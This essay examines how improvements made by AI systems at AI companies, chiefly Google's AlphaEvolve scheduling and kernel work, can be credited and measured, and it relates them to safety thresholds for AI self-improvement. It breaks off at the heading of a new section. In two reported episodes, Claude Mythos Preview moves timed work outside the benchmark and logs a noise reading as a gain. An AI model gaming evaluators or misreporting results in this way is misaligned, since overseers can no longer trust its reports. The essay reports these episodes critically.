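# Optimizations discovered by AI inside AI companies, and what they show about AI speeding up AI research

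## What it takes to credit an improvement to an AI system

Companies that develop large AI models, such as Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, use those models to improve the software and chips used to train and run later ones. A model may rewrite a program so that it runs faster, propose a rule for dividing work among the machines in a data center, or suggest a change to a circuit. An improvement is an *attributable win* if an AI developer is using it, its key idea or code can be traced to an AI system, and someone has measured its effect. AI also contributes through *diffuse assistance*, which is everyday help with coding, debugging, analysis and writing that can't be tied to a single discovery.

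Both add to *AI R&D acceleration*, which is how much faster AI progresses because AI systems take part in the research and engineering. Outsiders can examine only the attributable wins case by case, and these are easy to misread because people use "the AI discovered it" for claims that need quite different evidence.

### Where the computation goes

An AI developer uses its chips mainly for experiments, large training runs and serving. In experiments, researchers train many smaller models, and discard most of them, to learn which data, designs and training methods deserve a large run. In a large run, thousands of chips work for weeks or months to adjust the numerical parameters of one large model. Once the model is finished, the company serves it, which means running it for every request a user sends, for as long as the model is available.

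Companies rarely publish how they divide their chips among these jobs. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends that companies track the distribution of computing, along with other figures, and that governments collect this data in confidence.

Small percentage savings matter because AI companies run so many chips. If a company runs 100,000 chips and a software change removes 1% of the work, it gains the equivalent of 1,000 chips without having to buy, house or power more. It can use that capacity for a longer training run or more experiments, so even a saving in serving models to users can speed up research.

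By the same arithmetic, many headline speedups are smaller when measured over the total running time. If a program takes up a fraction *f* of that time and becomes *s* times as fast, the new total is (1 − *f*) + *f*/*s* of the old one. For example, if a program that takes up 10% of a training run becomes 25% faster (*s* = 1.25), the run takes 0.90 + 0.10/1.25 = 0.98 of its original time, a saving of 2%.

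Much of this work goes into *kernels*, which are small, heavily used programs that each carry out one operation on an AI chip, such as multiplying two matrices. Engineers measure a kernel's speed-up against a *baseline*, the earlier program, design or method. A kernel three times as fast as a plain first draft may still be slower than the version an expert tuned last year. *Headroom* is how much better than the baseline a program could get. If a kernel already keeps the chip's arithmetic units busy 95% of the time, nobody can make it more than about 5% faster without changing the calculation itself. A very large speed-up is therefore often a sign of a weak baseline.

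An AI system that searches for better programs also needs an *evaluator*, the automatic test or simulator that scores each candidate. For a kernel, this might be a script that compares the output with that of a trusted version and then times the run. A good evaluator lets the system try thousands of candidates unsupervised, but if the evaluator has a loophole, the system can raise the score without improving the program. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos Preview describes a test in which the model had to speed up the training of a language model. Mythos Preview found a function that ran outside the timed section of code and moved the computation there, so the timed section only had to look up the answer. Anthropic excluded such runs from its scores and had people check the best runs by hand.

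The last term, *counterfactual*, means what would have happened without the AI, including what engineers would have found anyway and when. If an engineer was due to rewrite a kernel next month, the counterfactual is that the company would have used the old kernel for another month and then switched to hers.

### Three claims in one sentence

"The AI discovered it" may be a claim about *origin*, that the AI produced the code or the key idea. This can usually be settled, at least roughly, from logs, drafts and the memories of the people involved. It may be a claim about *counterfactual effect*, that the result is better than it would have been without the AI. Supporting that claim takes evidence of what would have happened otherwise, such as what the engineers had planned and how fast they usually made similar gains. Or it may be a claim about *net effect*, that the gain outweighs the resources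 used to find, check and deploy the improvement. Those resources include the computation used in the search, the weeks spent building the evaluator, and the time needed to review the code and maintain a program that no employee wrote.

A hypothetical example shows how much these can differ. A company trains a model on 10,000 chips, and one kernel takes up 10% of the running time. An AI system writes a version that is 1.25 times as fast, which, by the formula above, frees the equivalent of 200 chips. No person wrote any of it, so the claim of origin is true. But in the week the new kernel goes into use, the chip's manufacturer releases a software library update with an equally fast kernel, and the company's engineers always install these updates. The training run would have gone just as quickly without the AI, so the counterfactual effect is zero. If the AI's search used 50,000 chip-hours,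 the net effect is a loss of those chip-hours and of the time engineers spent checking the kernel.

If the manufacturer's update instead arrives 90 days later, the AI has given the company the use of 200 chips for 90 days. That is 432,000 chip-hours, more than eight times what the search used. The kernel and its author are the same in both cases, so readers can't tell the cases apart if the company reports only the speed-up and who wrote the kernel.

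Conversely, an AI system can have a weak claim to a discovery that the company would not have made without it. An engineer may supply the whole idea and leave the system to write and test 5,000 variants, which no human team would have had time to do.

### Why safety policies depend on the answer

The safety concern is a feedback loop in which AI systems improve the software used to build better AI systems, which then make further improvements. Chan and colleagues think at least some speed-up from this loop is plausible, although a shortage of computation and the difficulty of fitting AI into real work could limit it. They worry that human institutions, which take years to respond to a new technology, will not keep up, and that safety research may gain less from AI than capabilities research does because safety is harder to measure. This is consistent with how automated search works, since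 it does best where someone can write a reliable evaluator. They also worry that automated researchers could produce more code and decisions than people can review.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, includes a version of this concern. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on December 2. Either of two findings meets the policy's threshold for automated research and development. One is that Anthropic's models could fully replace all the company's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress for reasons that likely relate to automation.

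Under the policy, Anthropic must observe or expect "double the rate of progress" in the overall capabilities of AI. It compares that rate with the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, rather than more staff, more computation or a general rise in productivity. Finally, the trend must look likely to lead to still greater acceleration.

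Doubling here means making two years' progress in one. The policy's example starts from a year in which computation grows threefold and *algorithmic efficiency* also improves threefold, so that a given level of AI performance takes a third of the computation it did before. Together these give a ninefold gain. A company moving at double speed would make that gain twice in one year, for a total of about 81-fold (9 × 9).

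Doubling each researcher's output is a much lower bar than doubling the pace of progress in capabilities. An earlier version of the threshold left unclear which of the two Anthropic meant, and Anthropic (2026) clarified in April 2026 that it meant progress in capabilities. According to the Anthropic system card from the same month, returns to research effort diminish, so with everything else held constant, doubling the pace would take far more than twice the staff or twice the output per person. The card also states that Anthropic cares about the model's own contribution and not "the aggregate pace of a lab that happens to use it". Heavy hiring or buying more chips would trigger a threshold based on overall pace alone.

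According to the card, if the overall pace of progress shows no acceleration, Anthropic can still be reasonably sure that AI is causing none. But this inference can fail if progress is slowing for other reasons, such as ideas becoming harder to find, while AI makes up the loss. The pace then stays level even though it would be far slower without AI. Under the July revision of the policy, Anthropic would not consider its threshold crossed in this case, because a level trend may well stay level. So a company could owe a large share of its progress to AI and remain below the threshold. Anthropic concedes in the policy's changelog that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". This difficulty matters in practice now that Anthropic, as Zinner reported in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), has determined that it meets the threshold based on the progress it expects.

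OpenAI and Google have comparable thresholds. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards at two levels of capability. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and at the Critical level it also requires safeguards during development. For AI self-improvement, High means that a model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, measured against a 2024 baseline. Critical means fully automated AI research, shown either by an agent that works as a superhuman research scientist or by a model that produces a generation's improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. That fivefold speed-up is considerably more than the doubling in Anthropic's threshold.

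OpenAI was still assessing models under this framework in September 2026, when its *Path to Astra* appeared, although Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company had begun a rewrite by August. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, an essay from May 2026, complains that OpenAI gives no criterion for telling a "superhuman" research scientist from the narrow superhuman skills that models already have. It also points out that self-improvement was the only tracked category for which the GPT-5.5 system card listed no outside evaluator. The second complaint is more serious for anyone trying to settle what a model contributed, because the company that judges the contribution also has a commercial interest in continuing.

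Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "critical capability levels" for machine learning research and development, the points at which a model's abilities could, if poorly managed, reduce society's overall capacity to handle AI risks. Once a model reaches such a level, Google requires a safety case, an argument showing that the remaining risk is acceptable, before the model is deployed outside the company or in high-risk ways inside it. Development may continue. For most risks, Google's testing assumes that someone else may try harder than its own testers did to draw out a dangerous ability. But Google does not expect any other group to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does, so it also counts its own record of accelerating that research as evidence. An improvement that an AI system makes to Google's software is therefore direct evidence of whether a model has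 reached the level, provided that Google has credited the improvement correctly.

### What to ask of each case

Crediting an improvement to an AI system first requires a description of what the AI found that is specific enough to check, such as a particular kernel, scheduling rule or circuit rather than "efficiency improvements". It also requires a known baseline. A gain over code that nobody had looked at may be as worth having as a gain over code that specialists have tuned for years, but it is much weaker evidence of what engineers could have done on their own.

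Credit also depends on who chose the problem and who built the evaluator. Chan and colleagues divide AI research into coming up with ideas and ranking them, designing experiments, running them, and analyzing the results. They note that current benchmarks mostly test software engineering and provide little evidence about the choice of ideas. When people have picked a problem with plenty of room for improvement and written a test that can identify a good answer, they have done a large part of the research before the AI system begins.

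Crediting an improvement requires knowing how the company measured it. The company may have timed one program on one chip, run a simulation, or compared the whole fleet before and after. Gains of 1% or 2% need care because they are about as large as the ordinary variation between runs. In one episode in the Anthropic system card, a user asked Claude Mythos Preview to make a program faster. After optimizing it, the model ran about 160 more experiments, most of which repeated identical code in the hope of a favorable reading. It recorded a stable median of about 7.58 microseconds in its notes, yet logged a run of 7.473 as a new best, an apparent gain of 1.4% from unchanged code. A real gain of that size across 100,000 chips would be equivalent to adding 1,400 chips.

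Finally, how far to trust a claim depends on who has checked it. The code, logs and engineers' plans are normally private, so often only the company's own staff can test whether the AI system produced the improvement, let alone what the engineers would have done without it. Publishing the code lets outsiders repeat the timing, but not check what the engineers would have done otherwise. For figures too sensitive to publish, Chan and colleagues suggest disclosing them to a few outside auditors or government officials, who could at least compare the company's account with its records.

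## AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule for Google's data centers

One of the best documented gains attributable to AI is a short formula that helps decide which machine in a Google data center runs which job. The formula was written by AlphaEvolve, a system Google DeepMind built to improve programs, and Google has used it throughout its data centers since at least spring 2024. According to Google, the formula recovers an average of 0.7% of its worldwide computing resources. Google has also used AlphaEvolve on kernels for training its Gemini models and on circuits for its AI chips.

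### How AlphaEvolve works

AlphaEvolve keeps a collection of programs, makes altered copies of the better ones, tests the copies and uses the results to choose what to alter next. Programmers have evolved code this way for decades, but they had to write the rules for altering it by hand, whereas AlphaEvolve uses large language models to make the alterations. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe the process in *AlphaEvolve*, the white paper Google DeepMind published when it announced the system.

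A person first supplies a complete program that solves the problem, however badly. Special comments in the code mark the blocks that AlphaEvolve may change, and everything else stays fixed. The person also writes the evaluator, usually a Python function that returns one or more scores, with higher scores being better. AlphaEvolve then repeats the following loop:

1. It draws a "parent" program from its database, along with several other programs to serve as inspiration.
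2. It builds a prompt from these programs, their scores, general instructions and any background the user has provided, such as equations or research papers.
3. A Gemini model replies with edits, each of which quotes a piece of the existing code and gives its replacement.
4. AlphaEvolve applies the edits to the parent, which produces a new program.
5. The evaluator runs the new program and scores it.
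6. The new program goes into the database with its scores and may become a parent in a later round.

The version of AlphaEvolve in the white paper uses Gemini 2.0 Flash, which quickly produces many ideas, and the slower Gemini 2.0 Pro, which occasionally contributes a better one. In some applications, a model also suggests changes to the instructions in its own prompts, and AlphaEvolve evolves those instructions in a separate database.

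AlphaEvolve's database is based on ideas from two older methods for preserving variety, because a search that always copied the top-scoring program would soon settle on small variations of one idea. One method keeps the best program of each of many types, and the other lets separate groups of programs evolve mostly apart.

Testing candidates can take far more computing than writing them. Users can arrange tests in order of difficulty, so that weak candidates fail an easy test before reaching one that takes more computing. Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to spend around 100 hours of computing on a single candidate, because AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of candidates, while FunSearch, its predecessor at Google DeepMind, used millions.

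### Which parts of the system matter

Novikov and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve with *ablations*, experiments that remove one part of a system and measure how much worse it does. They used two mathematical tasks. One was to find ways of multiplying small matrices with fewer multiplications of individual numbers. The other was the kissing number problem, which asks how many spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping.

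"AlphaEvolve: A coding agent for scientific and algorithmic discovery" reports tests of five separate changes to the system on the matrix task. One switched off evolution, so the model received the same starting program every time. The others removed background information from the prompts, stopped the prompts from evolving, let AlphaEvolve change only one function instead of the whole file, and replaced the mixture of models with a single small one. The tests on the sphere task covered only the removal of evolution and of background information. Each version was run three times, and on average every change made the results clearly worse.

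These experiments can't show how much each part contributed to the scheduling rule. Neither task involves scheduling, and the rule came from an early version of AlphaEvolve. Google released its first Gemini 2.0 models in December 2024, months after the rule went into use, so the early version presumably relied on older models.

Later work also raises doubts about how much evolutionary search adds. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) tested two much simpler methods on nine mathematical problems. Independent random sampling, which asks a model for many separate solutions, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published result on two of the nine. Sequential sampling, in which later attempts build on earlier ones, did so on four, probably with a smaller budget and less expert knowledge. *ShinkaEvolve* (2025), which describes a similar open-source system, found that favoring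 high-scoring solutions as starting points worked better than choosing them at random or always building on the current best. But sequential sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of the nine problems.

Together, the results suggest that showing the model its earlier attempts helps, but that an elaborate database may not be necessary. If so, more of the credit for a discovery belongs to the language model and the people who set up the problem and the evaluator.

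### Borg and stranded resources

Borg is Google's cluster manager, the software that decides where programs run in the company's data centers. Verma, Pedrosa and colleagues reported in *Large-scale cluster management at Google with Borg* (2015) that it ran hundreds of thousands of jobs from many thousands of applications, on clusters of up to tens of thousands of machines each. Gmail, Google Docs and web search are among the services that depend on it, according to a blog summary with the same title (2015). Borg also runs batch jobs, which process data in the background and can wait.

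Each job needs some processor capacity, counted in cores, and some memory. A machine with no memory left can't take another job even if half its cores are idle. Those idle cores are *stranded*, which means Google has paid for working cores that no job can use. Memory is stranded in the same way on a machine whose cores are all busy.

Avoiding this is a version of the bin-packing problem, which is to fit items of different sizes into as few containers as possible. No known fast method solves every large case exactly. Borg also has to place jobs as they arrive, without knowing which will come next, so it relies on a *heuristic*, a rule that usually gives good results without guaranteeing the best one. Borg first finds the machines that can run a job, then scores them and picks one with a high score.

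Google's engineers had worked on this scoring long before AlphaEvolve. According to *A Taxonomy of Schedulers* (2025), Borg at first spread jobs evenly over its machines, which left free space in fragments too small for large jobs. The engineers later adopted a hybrid method that tries to balance the use of different resources. Another blog summary, *Large-scale cluster management at Google with Borg* (2017), reports that the hybrid's packing efficiency was 5% higher than that of "best fit", which fills each machine as tightly as possible. Best fit left too little spare capacity for bursts of activity and for users who misjudged what their jobs needed.

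The baseline for AlphaEvolve's rule had therefore already been developed with some care, although the white paper doesn't print the function that the rule replaced, and it may differ from the 2015 hybrid. There was still some room for improvement. Google DeepMind's *MuZero, AlphaZero, and AlphaDev* (2023) describes Borg's rules as hand-coded compromises, designed to suit all workloads because engineers couldn't write separate rules for every changing mix of jobs.

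### The formula, with two jobs and two machines

AlphaEvolve's rule takes four numbers: the cores and memory that a job needs, and the cores and memory that are free on a machine. Let *c* be the share of the machine's free cores that the job would take, and *m* the share of its free memory. The score is

score = −(*c* + *m* + *c*/*m* + *m*/*c*)

Every score is negative, and the best machine is the one whose score is closest to zero. Borg considers some other objectives as well.

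The two fractions have their lowest total when the job would take the same share of a machine's free cores as of its free memory. Each fraction then equals 1, and the total is 2. If one share is twice the other, the total is 2.5, and if it is four times the other, the total is 4.25. The fractions therefore favor a machine whose free cores and memory are in the same proportion as the job's needs. Whatever remains after the job starts is in that proportion too, and neither resource runs out long before the other.

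The standalone terms *c* and *m* lower the score of a machine that the job would nearly fill. They add up to at most 2, so a large mismatch always outweighs them. A machine with a four-to-one mismatch scores below any perfectly matched machine that can run the job, even one that the job would fill completely.

Suppose machine A has 8 free cores and 32 GB of free memory, and machine B has 16 free cores and 16 GB. Job 1 arrives and needs 4 cores and 16 GB.

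| | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of free cores (*c*) | 4/8 = 0.5 | 4/16 = 0.25 |
| Share of free memory (*m*) | 16/32 = 0.5 | 16/16 = 1 |
| Score | −(0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 1) = −3 | −(0.25 + 1 + 0.25 + 4) = −5.5 |

Machine A has the higher score, so job 1 goes there. Job 2, which needs 12 cores and 12 GB, then arrives and fits on B. Both jobs run, and each machine still has 4 cores and some memory free.

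A rule that looked for the tightest fit in memory would have put job 1 on B, because the job needs exactly the 16 GB that B has free. B would then have no memory left, which would strand its 12 idle cores. Job 2 would not fit on A, which has only 8 cores, so it would have to wait while 20 cores stood idle across the two machines.

AlphaEvolve's rule can also place jobs badly. For example, another machine, C, might have exactly 4 free cores and 16 GB of free memory. Job 1 would fill C completely and strand nothing, but the job goes to A because A scores higher (−3, against −4 for C). If the next job needs all 8 cores and 32 GB that A had free, it can't run. Novikov and colleagues describe the function as tailored to Google's workloads and capacity, and how well it packs jobs depends on how often such cases come up there. Nobody could work that out from the formula alone, so testing the rule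 is very important.

### Testing the rule and choosing it over a neural network

AlphaEvolve started from the scoring function that Borg was already using. Google scored each candidate by running a simulator of its data centers on historical snapshots of jobs and capacity from across the fleet. The team then tested the winning function on recent snapshots that were not used in the search, to guard against a rule that worked only for the days it was tuned on. The new function beat the old one, and Google deployed it across the fleet.

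*Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (Shen, Huang and Dong, 2026) warns that a candidate may do well on a simulator or a recorded workload and still cost more once it is in use. Google limited this risk by using the function only to rank machines that Borg has already found able to run the job. A bad function could therefore waste space, but it could not send a job to a machine without enough memory.

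Google could also have used deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error which decisions bring the highest reward. In the 2023 article, Google DeepMind reported experimental trials on Borg of AlphaZero, a system of this kind best known for playing chess and Go. AlphaZero reduced the proportion of underused hardware by up to 19%. Novikov and colleagues write that Google chose AlphaEvolve over a deep reinforcement learning approach because AlphaEvolve's code performed better and was easier to understand, debug, predict and deploy. They don't identify the other approach as AlphaZero or give its results.

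These advantages matter a lot in software that most of Google's services depend on. An engineer can read the formula in a minute and work out on paper why it favored one machine over another, as in the example above. If something goes wrong, she can restore the old function. A neural network's decisions come from many learned parameters, so if it began to place jobs oddly after the workload changed, she might struggle to find out why.

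The 19% from the AlphaZero trials can't be compared directly with AlphaEvolve's 0.7%, because the 19% is a share of the underused hardware and the 0.7% is a share of the whole fleet. If 3.7% of the fleet were underused, cutting that by 19% would recover about 0.7% of the fleet. If more than 3.7% were underused, AlphaZero's best trial result would mean a bigger saving than AlphaEvolve's rule. Google has not published the figures needed to tell which saving was bigger.

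### What the 0.7% measures

The percentage is a share of all the computing resources in Google's fleet. The recovered capacity is scattered in small amounts over many machines, and Novikov and colleagues say it would otherwise be stranded. They don't report how much capacity is still stranded or explain how they combine cores and memory into one percentage.

Borg gives the recovered capacity to whatever Google job it places next, which may be a Gmail server, a batch job for advertising or a data-processing step for training a model. Google doesn't publish the share that goes to AI research. The rule considers only cores and memory, whereas training large models depends mainly on specialized AI chips, so the 0.7% figure doesn't mean 0.7% more capacity for training. Extra capacity speeds up AI researchers' work only if they were short of it.

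Novikov and colleagues report that data from across the fleet after deployment confirmed the simulator's results, but they don't describe how Google made the comparison. If Google compared the fleet before and after the change, a shift in the mix of jobs could have produced a difference of 0.7% by itself. A staged rollout, with some clusters temporarily keeping the old rule, would give much stronger evidence. Google has enough machines to measure a gain of this size precisely if it has a proper comparison group.

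A rule that does better on average can also do worse in some places. In *Robustness Starts with the Objective*, Karimi, Bostandoost and colleagues (2026) used real request data from Microsoft's cloud service to study a related problem. They had a language model write rules for choosing which requests to admit to a batch of work on an AI chip when capacity is limited. When the search rewarded average improvement over the existing first-come, first-served rule, the new rules did about 30% better on average. However, they did worse on 7.5% of the request streams, and the average loss over the worst 5% of streams was 9.2%. The rules turned away low-value requests to leave room for better ones, but this failed when the stream ended early. Google has not published how its gain varies between clusters, so some may pack slightly worse than before even though the fleet as a whole packs better.

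Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the May 14 announcement of the system, states that the rule had been in production for over a year. That is long enough to include holidays, seasonal peaks and new products, so if Google kept measuring, the gain did not depend on one favorable month. Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025), in *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud*, repeated the figure of 0.7% that December. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a report on the system's first year after its announcement, gives no newer figure for Borg. The 0.7% figure also becomes harder to interpret with time, because it compares the rule with a function that Google stopped using by 2024, and its engineers might well have improved that function since then had it stayed in use.

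The evidence for the figure comes entirely from Google. In *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* (2025), Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, found the efficiency gains impressive but said he couldn't evaluate them in depth, partly because Google had given too little information and partly because he is not an expert in these areas. He asked Google to publish how much human time, how many attempts and how much computing its successes and failures had taken.

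Outsiders can check more now than in May 2025, when Google had not opened AlphaEvolve to outside researchers, as Scientific American's *New Google AI Chatbot Tackles Complex Math and Science* reported. In 2026 Tamulevičius, an engineer at Google, announced that it was generally available to Google Cloud customers. The scoring formula is public, and Google has released records of Borg's workloads for research, so outsiders could compare the formula with standard packing rules. Reproducing the 0.7% would also require the old function and the 2024 workloads, which Google has kept private.

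### What people did and what AlphaEvolve did

According to the white paper, AlphaEvolve wrote the code, including the formula's way of weighing a mismatch against the room left on a machine. Borg's engineers had already been trying to keep cores and memory in balance for about a decade.

People made most of the other decisions. Novikov told VentureBeat in May 2025 that the team looks for critical software where a speedup would have the most impact, and concentrates on problems with clear evaluators. For Borg, people reduced scheduling a whole fleet to a function with four inputs and one output. They supplied the simulator, the historical data, and the existing function as a starting point. They also held back data for the final test, compared the resulting seven-line function with reinforcement learning, and decided to deploy it. The white paper's acknowledgments name five people who jointly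 led the scheduling work, three who contributed significantly, six who advised on it and four who reviewed it.

The acknowledgments don't show how many hours these people spent, and Google may have had the simulator already. But preparing a problem for AlphaEvolve can be slow. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how experts use the system for mathematics, found that the experts worked over many months to discover the hidden constraints and scoring methods that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

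If Google's figure of 0.7% is even roughly right, the rule almost certainly frees more computing time than the search for it used. Suppose AlphaEvolve tried 5,000 candidates and spent 100 hours of one machine's time on each, which is probably far too much for a formula this short. The search would have used 500,000 machine-hours. On a fleet of 100,000 machines, the rule would free the equivalent of 700 machines, or 16,800 machine-hours a day. At that rate, it would take about a month to free as much computing time as the search used.

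It is much less certain how much of the 0.7% Google would have missed without AlphaEvolve. It could be very little or nearly all, because the figure compares the new rule only with the function it replaced. Google might instead have deployed its reinforcement learning system, which could have recovered part of the same capacity. Engineers with the same simulator might have found a similar formula by hand. A conventional search might also have found one, since the function consists of two ratios and a few arithmetic operations. Novikov and colleagues note that older evolutionary methods, which used no language models, had succeeded on scheduling problems, but they don't report trying one on this problem.

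## Faster kernels for training Gemini

At Google, AlphaEvolve also found a rule for dividing up the work of a kernel that multiplies matrices on the specialized chips used to train Gemini. Novikov and colleagues report that the rule made the kernel 23% faster on average and shortened Gemini's training by 1%.

### Tiling

Training a neural network consists largely of multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. To compute one entry of the product, a chip takes a row of the first matrix and a column of the second, multiplies them number by number, and adds the results. It uses each row and column again for many other entries. The chip stores the matrices in a large main memory that is slow to read, and it has a much smaller, faster memory next to its arithmetic units. If it fetched every row and column from main memory each time, the arithmetic units would be idle most of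 the time.

*Tiling* reduces the waiting. The kernel cuts the matrices into blocks, or tiles, that fit in the fast memory, and does all the work on one pair of tiles before fetching the next. If both matrices have 4,096 rows and columns, computing each entry of the product separately means reading about 137 billion numbers from main memory. Tiles of 128 by 128 reduce that to about 1.1 billion, and tiles of 256 by 256 to about half as many.

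Larger tiles are not always better, because they have to share the fast memory with partial results and with data for neighboring operations. They can also fit the matrix badly. If a matrix has 300 rows and each tile covers 256, the kernel needs two tiles and fills the remaining 212 rows with zeros, which wastes 41% of the arithmetic. Tiles of 128 rows waste only 22%, but they require more reads from main memory. Tiles of 100 rows fit exactly, but if the arithmetic unit handles 128 rows at a time, 28 of those go unused on every pass, which also wastes 22%.

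The best tile size therefore depends on the shapes of the matrices as well as on the chip. According to Novikov and colleagues, it also depends on any extra operations that engineers have merged into the kernel and on details of the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip. Engineers usually choose a tile size in one of two ways. With *autotuning*, they try many tile sizes for each shape and keep the fastest, but a researcher who changes the shapes has to wait while the tuning runs again. The other way is to use a heuristic that immediately returns a tile size for any shape, but writing a good one requires someone who knows both the kernel and the chip very well.

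### The search for a better rule

Google used AlphaEvolve to improve the heuristic. The team automatically collected the matrix shapes the kernel's users were working with and gave half of them to the search. For each candidate heuristic, the evaluator timed the kernel on Google's own AI chips, called TPUs. The team kept the other half to test whether the final heuristic also worked on shapes not used in the search.

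This measurement was more direct than the one for the scheduling rule, which came from a simulator. It also left little room for cheating, because a candidate could choose only the tile sizes, which affect the kernel's speed but not the result of the multiplication. A candidate had no way to move work outside the timed section, as Claude Mythos Preview did in Anthropic's test.

The baseline was the heuristic that Google's experts had already designed, which is much harder to beat than a first draft. But Novikov and colleagues don't compare the new rule with autotuning. They object that autotuning interrupts research, which matters most in small experiments, where shapes change often. In a training run that lasts for weeks, the shapes mostly stay the same, so engineers could tune for each one once. If they had done so for the large Gemini runs, they might have gained some of the 1% without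 AlphaEvolve.

The white paper also doesn't state whether the team calculated the average of 23% from only the test shapes, or whether it gave common shapes more weight than rare ones. The test shapes came from the same group of users as the search shapes, so they can't show how well the rule would work for a future model with a different design.

### Why 23% becomes 1%

If the kernel takes up a fraction *f* of the training run and becomes 1.23 times as fast, the share of the run that Google saves is

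saving = *f* × (1 − 1/1.23) = *f* × 0.187

For the saving to be 1%, *f* must be about 0.053, so the kernel took up a little over 5% of the training time. This estimate is rough because Google rounded its figure. A true saving between 0.5% and 1.5% would put the kernel's share between 2.7% and 8%. The formula also assumes that every second saved in the kernel shortens the run by a second. If the chips finished their multiplications sooner but then had to wait for data from other chips, the kernel's share was larger than 5%.

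The same formula limits what anyone could gain by improving this kernel further:

| Kernel speed compared with the old version | Training time saved |
|---|---|
| 1.23 times | 1.0% |
| 2 times | 2.7% |
| 10 times | 4.8% |
| Infinitely fast | 5.3% |

Making the same kernel another 23% faster would also save less time than the first improvement did. After that improvement, the kernel takes up about 4.4% of the shorter training run, so the second would save 0.8%. To keep saving 1% at a time, Google would have to find other slow parts of the training process that can still be made faster.

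A 1% saving is still worth having. A hypothetical run on 10,000 chips for 90 days uses 21.6 million chip-hours, and 1% of that is 216,000. If AlphaEvolve tested 5,000 candidates and ran each on one chip for an hour, the tests would have used 5,000 chip-hours. The new rule would have saved that much within the first three days of the run.

Novikov and colleagues report that Google has deployed the heuristic in production, so it counts as an attributable win. They don't report which Gemini model the 1% refers to, or whether Google measured it on a full run or calculated it from the kernel's share of training time. Measuring it directly would have been easy, because training repeats nearly the same step many thousands of times. Timing a few thousand steps with and without the heuristic would show a 1% difference quite reliably.

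### A faster attention kernel, for serving

AlphaEvolve achieved a larger speedup on *attention*, the operation a language model uses to relate each word in a text to the others. Google computes it with FlashAttention, a widely used method that, like tiling, processes data in blocks that fit in fast memory. The white paper gives a speedup of 32% for the FlashAttention kernel, while Novikov and colleagues put it at up to 32.5% in the announcement from the same week. AlphaEvolve also made the steps that prepare the kernel's inputs and process its outputs 15% faster.

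In the attention project, AlphaEvolve edited the code that a compiler produces partway through translating a program into instructions for the chip. Engineers read this intermediate code to find bugs but don't normally edit it, and the compiler has already optimized it heavily. A bad edit could change the program's output as well as its speed, so the evaluator compared each candidate's output with that of the original code on random inputs. Human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for every possible input. The tiling rule didn't need this proof, so the attention project required more human checking.

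The FlashAttention result doesn't affect how fast Gemini trains, though it is sometimes listed beside the 1% saving. The team optimized a configuration for a model that serves users on GPUs, the type of chip that Nvidia sells, whereas the tiling rule is for TPUs. Neither the white paper nor the announcement reports that Google put the faster code into use, so this is a promising test result, not yet a gain that can be credited to AI. The white paper describes it as a demonstration whose improvements might go into compilers later, and the announcement mentions "future savings" in computing and energy.

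The faster kernel's saving in serving also can't be calculated, because Google hasn't published what share of the running time attention takes up. If it were a fifth, a 32% speedup would save just under 5% of the running time. Attention takes up a larger share in long conversations than in short ones, so the saving would vary between requests.

### Months of engineering in a few days

Novikov and colleagues also write that AlphaEvolve cut the time needed to optimize the kernel from "several months of dedicated engineering effort" to days of automated experiments. This claim about labor doesn't follow from the 23% or the 1%, because the rule would speed up training just as much if it had taken ten years to write.

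The evidence for the labor claim is much weaker. The announcement gives "weeks of expert effort" while the white paper gives several months, and neither cites a source. Google did not publish how long its experts spent on the old heuristic, how many of them worked on it, or how many days the search ran.

The comparison also counts all of the human work on one side but only the automated part on the other. Before the search could start, someone had to decide that tiling was worth the effort, collect the shapes and build an evaluator that timed the kernel on real chips. The white paper's acknowledgments list one person who led the kernel project, one who contributed significantly, two who advised on it and five who reviewed it, and two of the main authors also worked on it. These people may have needed only a few days, since timing a kernel is simple compared with the mathematical problems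 that took experts many months, according to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*. But the white paper doesn't count their time. People still seem to do this part of the work. In *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026), one customer, Dmitrii Batkovich, a director of engineering at the software company JetBrains, says that "engineers still own the benchmark, review, and release decision".

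Google also can't claim the full savings in both labor and training time. If experts could have written an equally good rule in three months, AlphaEvolve saved those months of labor, but the 1% reduction in training time counts as a gain only until the experts would have finished. Over 90 days, that is less than one day of training. If the experts could never have matched the rule, the 1% gain lasts for as long as Google uses the kernel, but the experts' months of work would have produced a worse rule than AlphaEvolve's days did, so the difference in time doesn't measure the labor saved.

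The labor saving may still turn out to be the more important of the two. Every new generation of TPUs needs new heuristics, and a company has many kernels but few people who can tune them well. If tuning takes days, engineers can tune kernels they would otherwise have had no time for. *Google MaxKernel Boosts TPU Throughput by 2.32x* (Voss, 2026) describes a newer Google system that writes and optimizes TPU kernels, with or without human involvement. Its versions of eight production kernels were on average 2.32 times as fast as human-written ones, and the average on a set of 50 test tasks was 1.58 times. Making a kernel with a 5.3% share of a training run 2.32 times as fast would save 3% of the run. The eight kernels may have smaller or larger shares, though, and such a big gain suggests that the human-written versions had more room for improvement than the tiling rule did.

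### Cache replacement in two days

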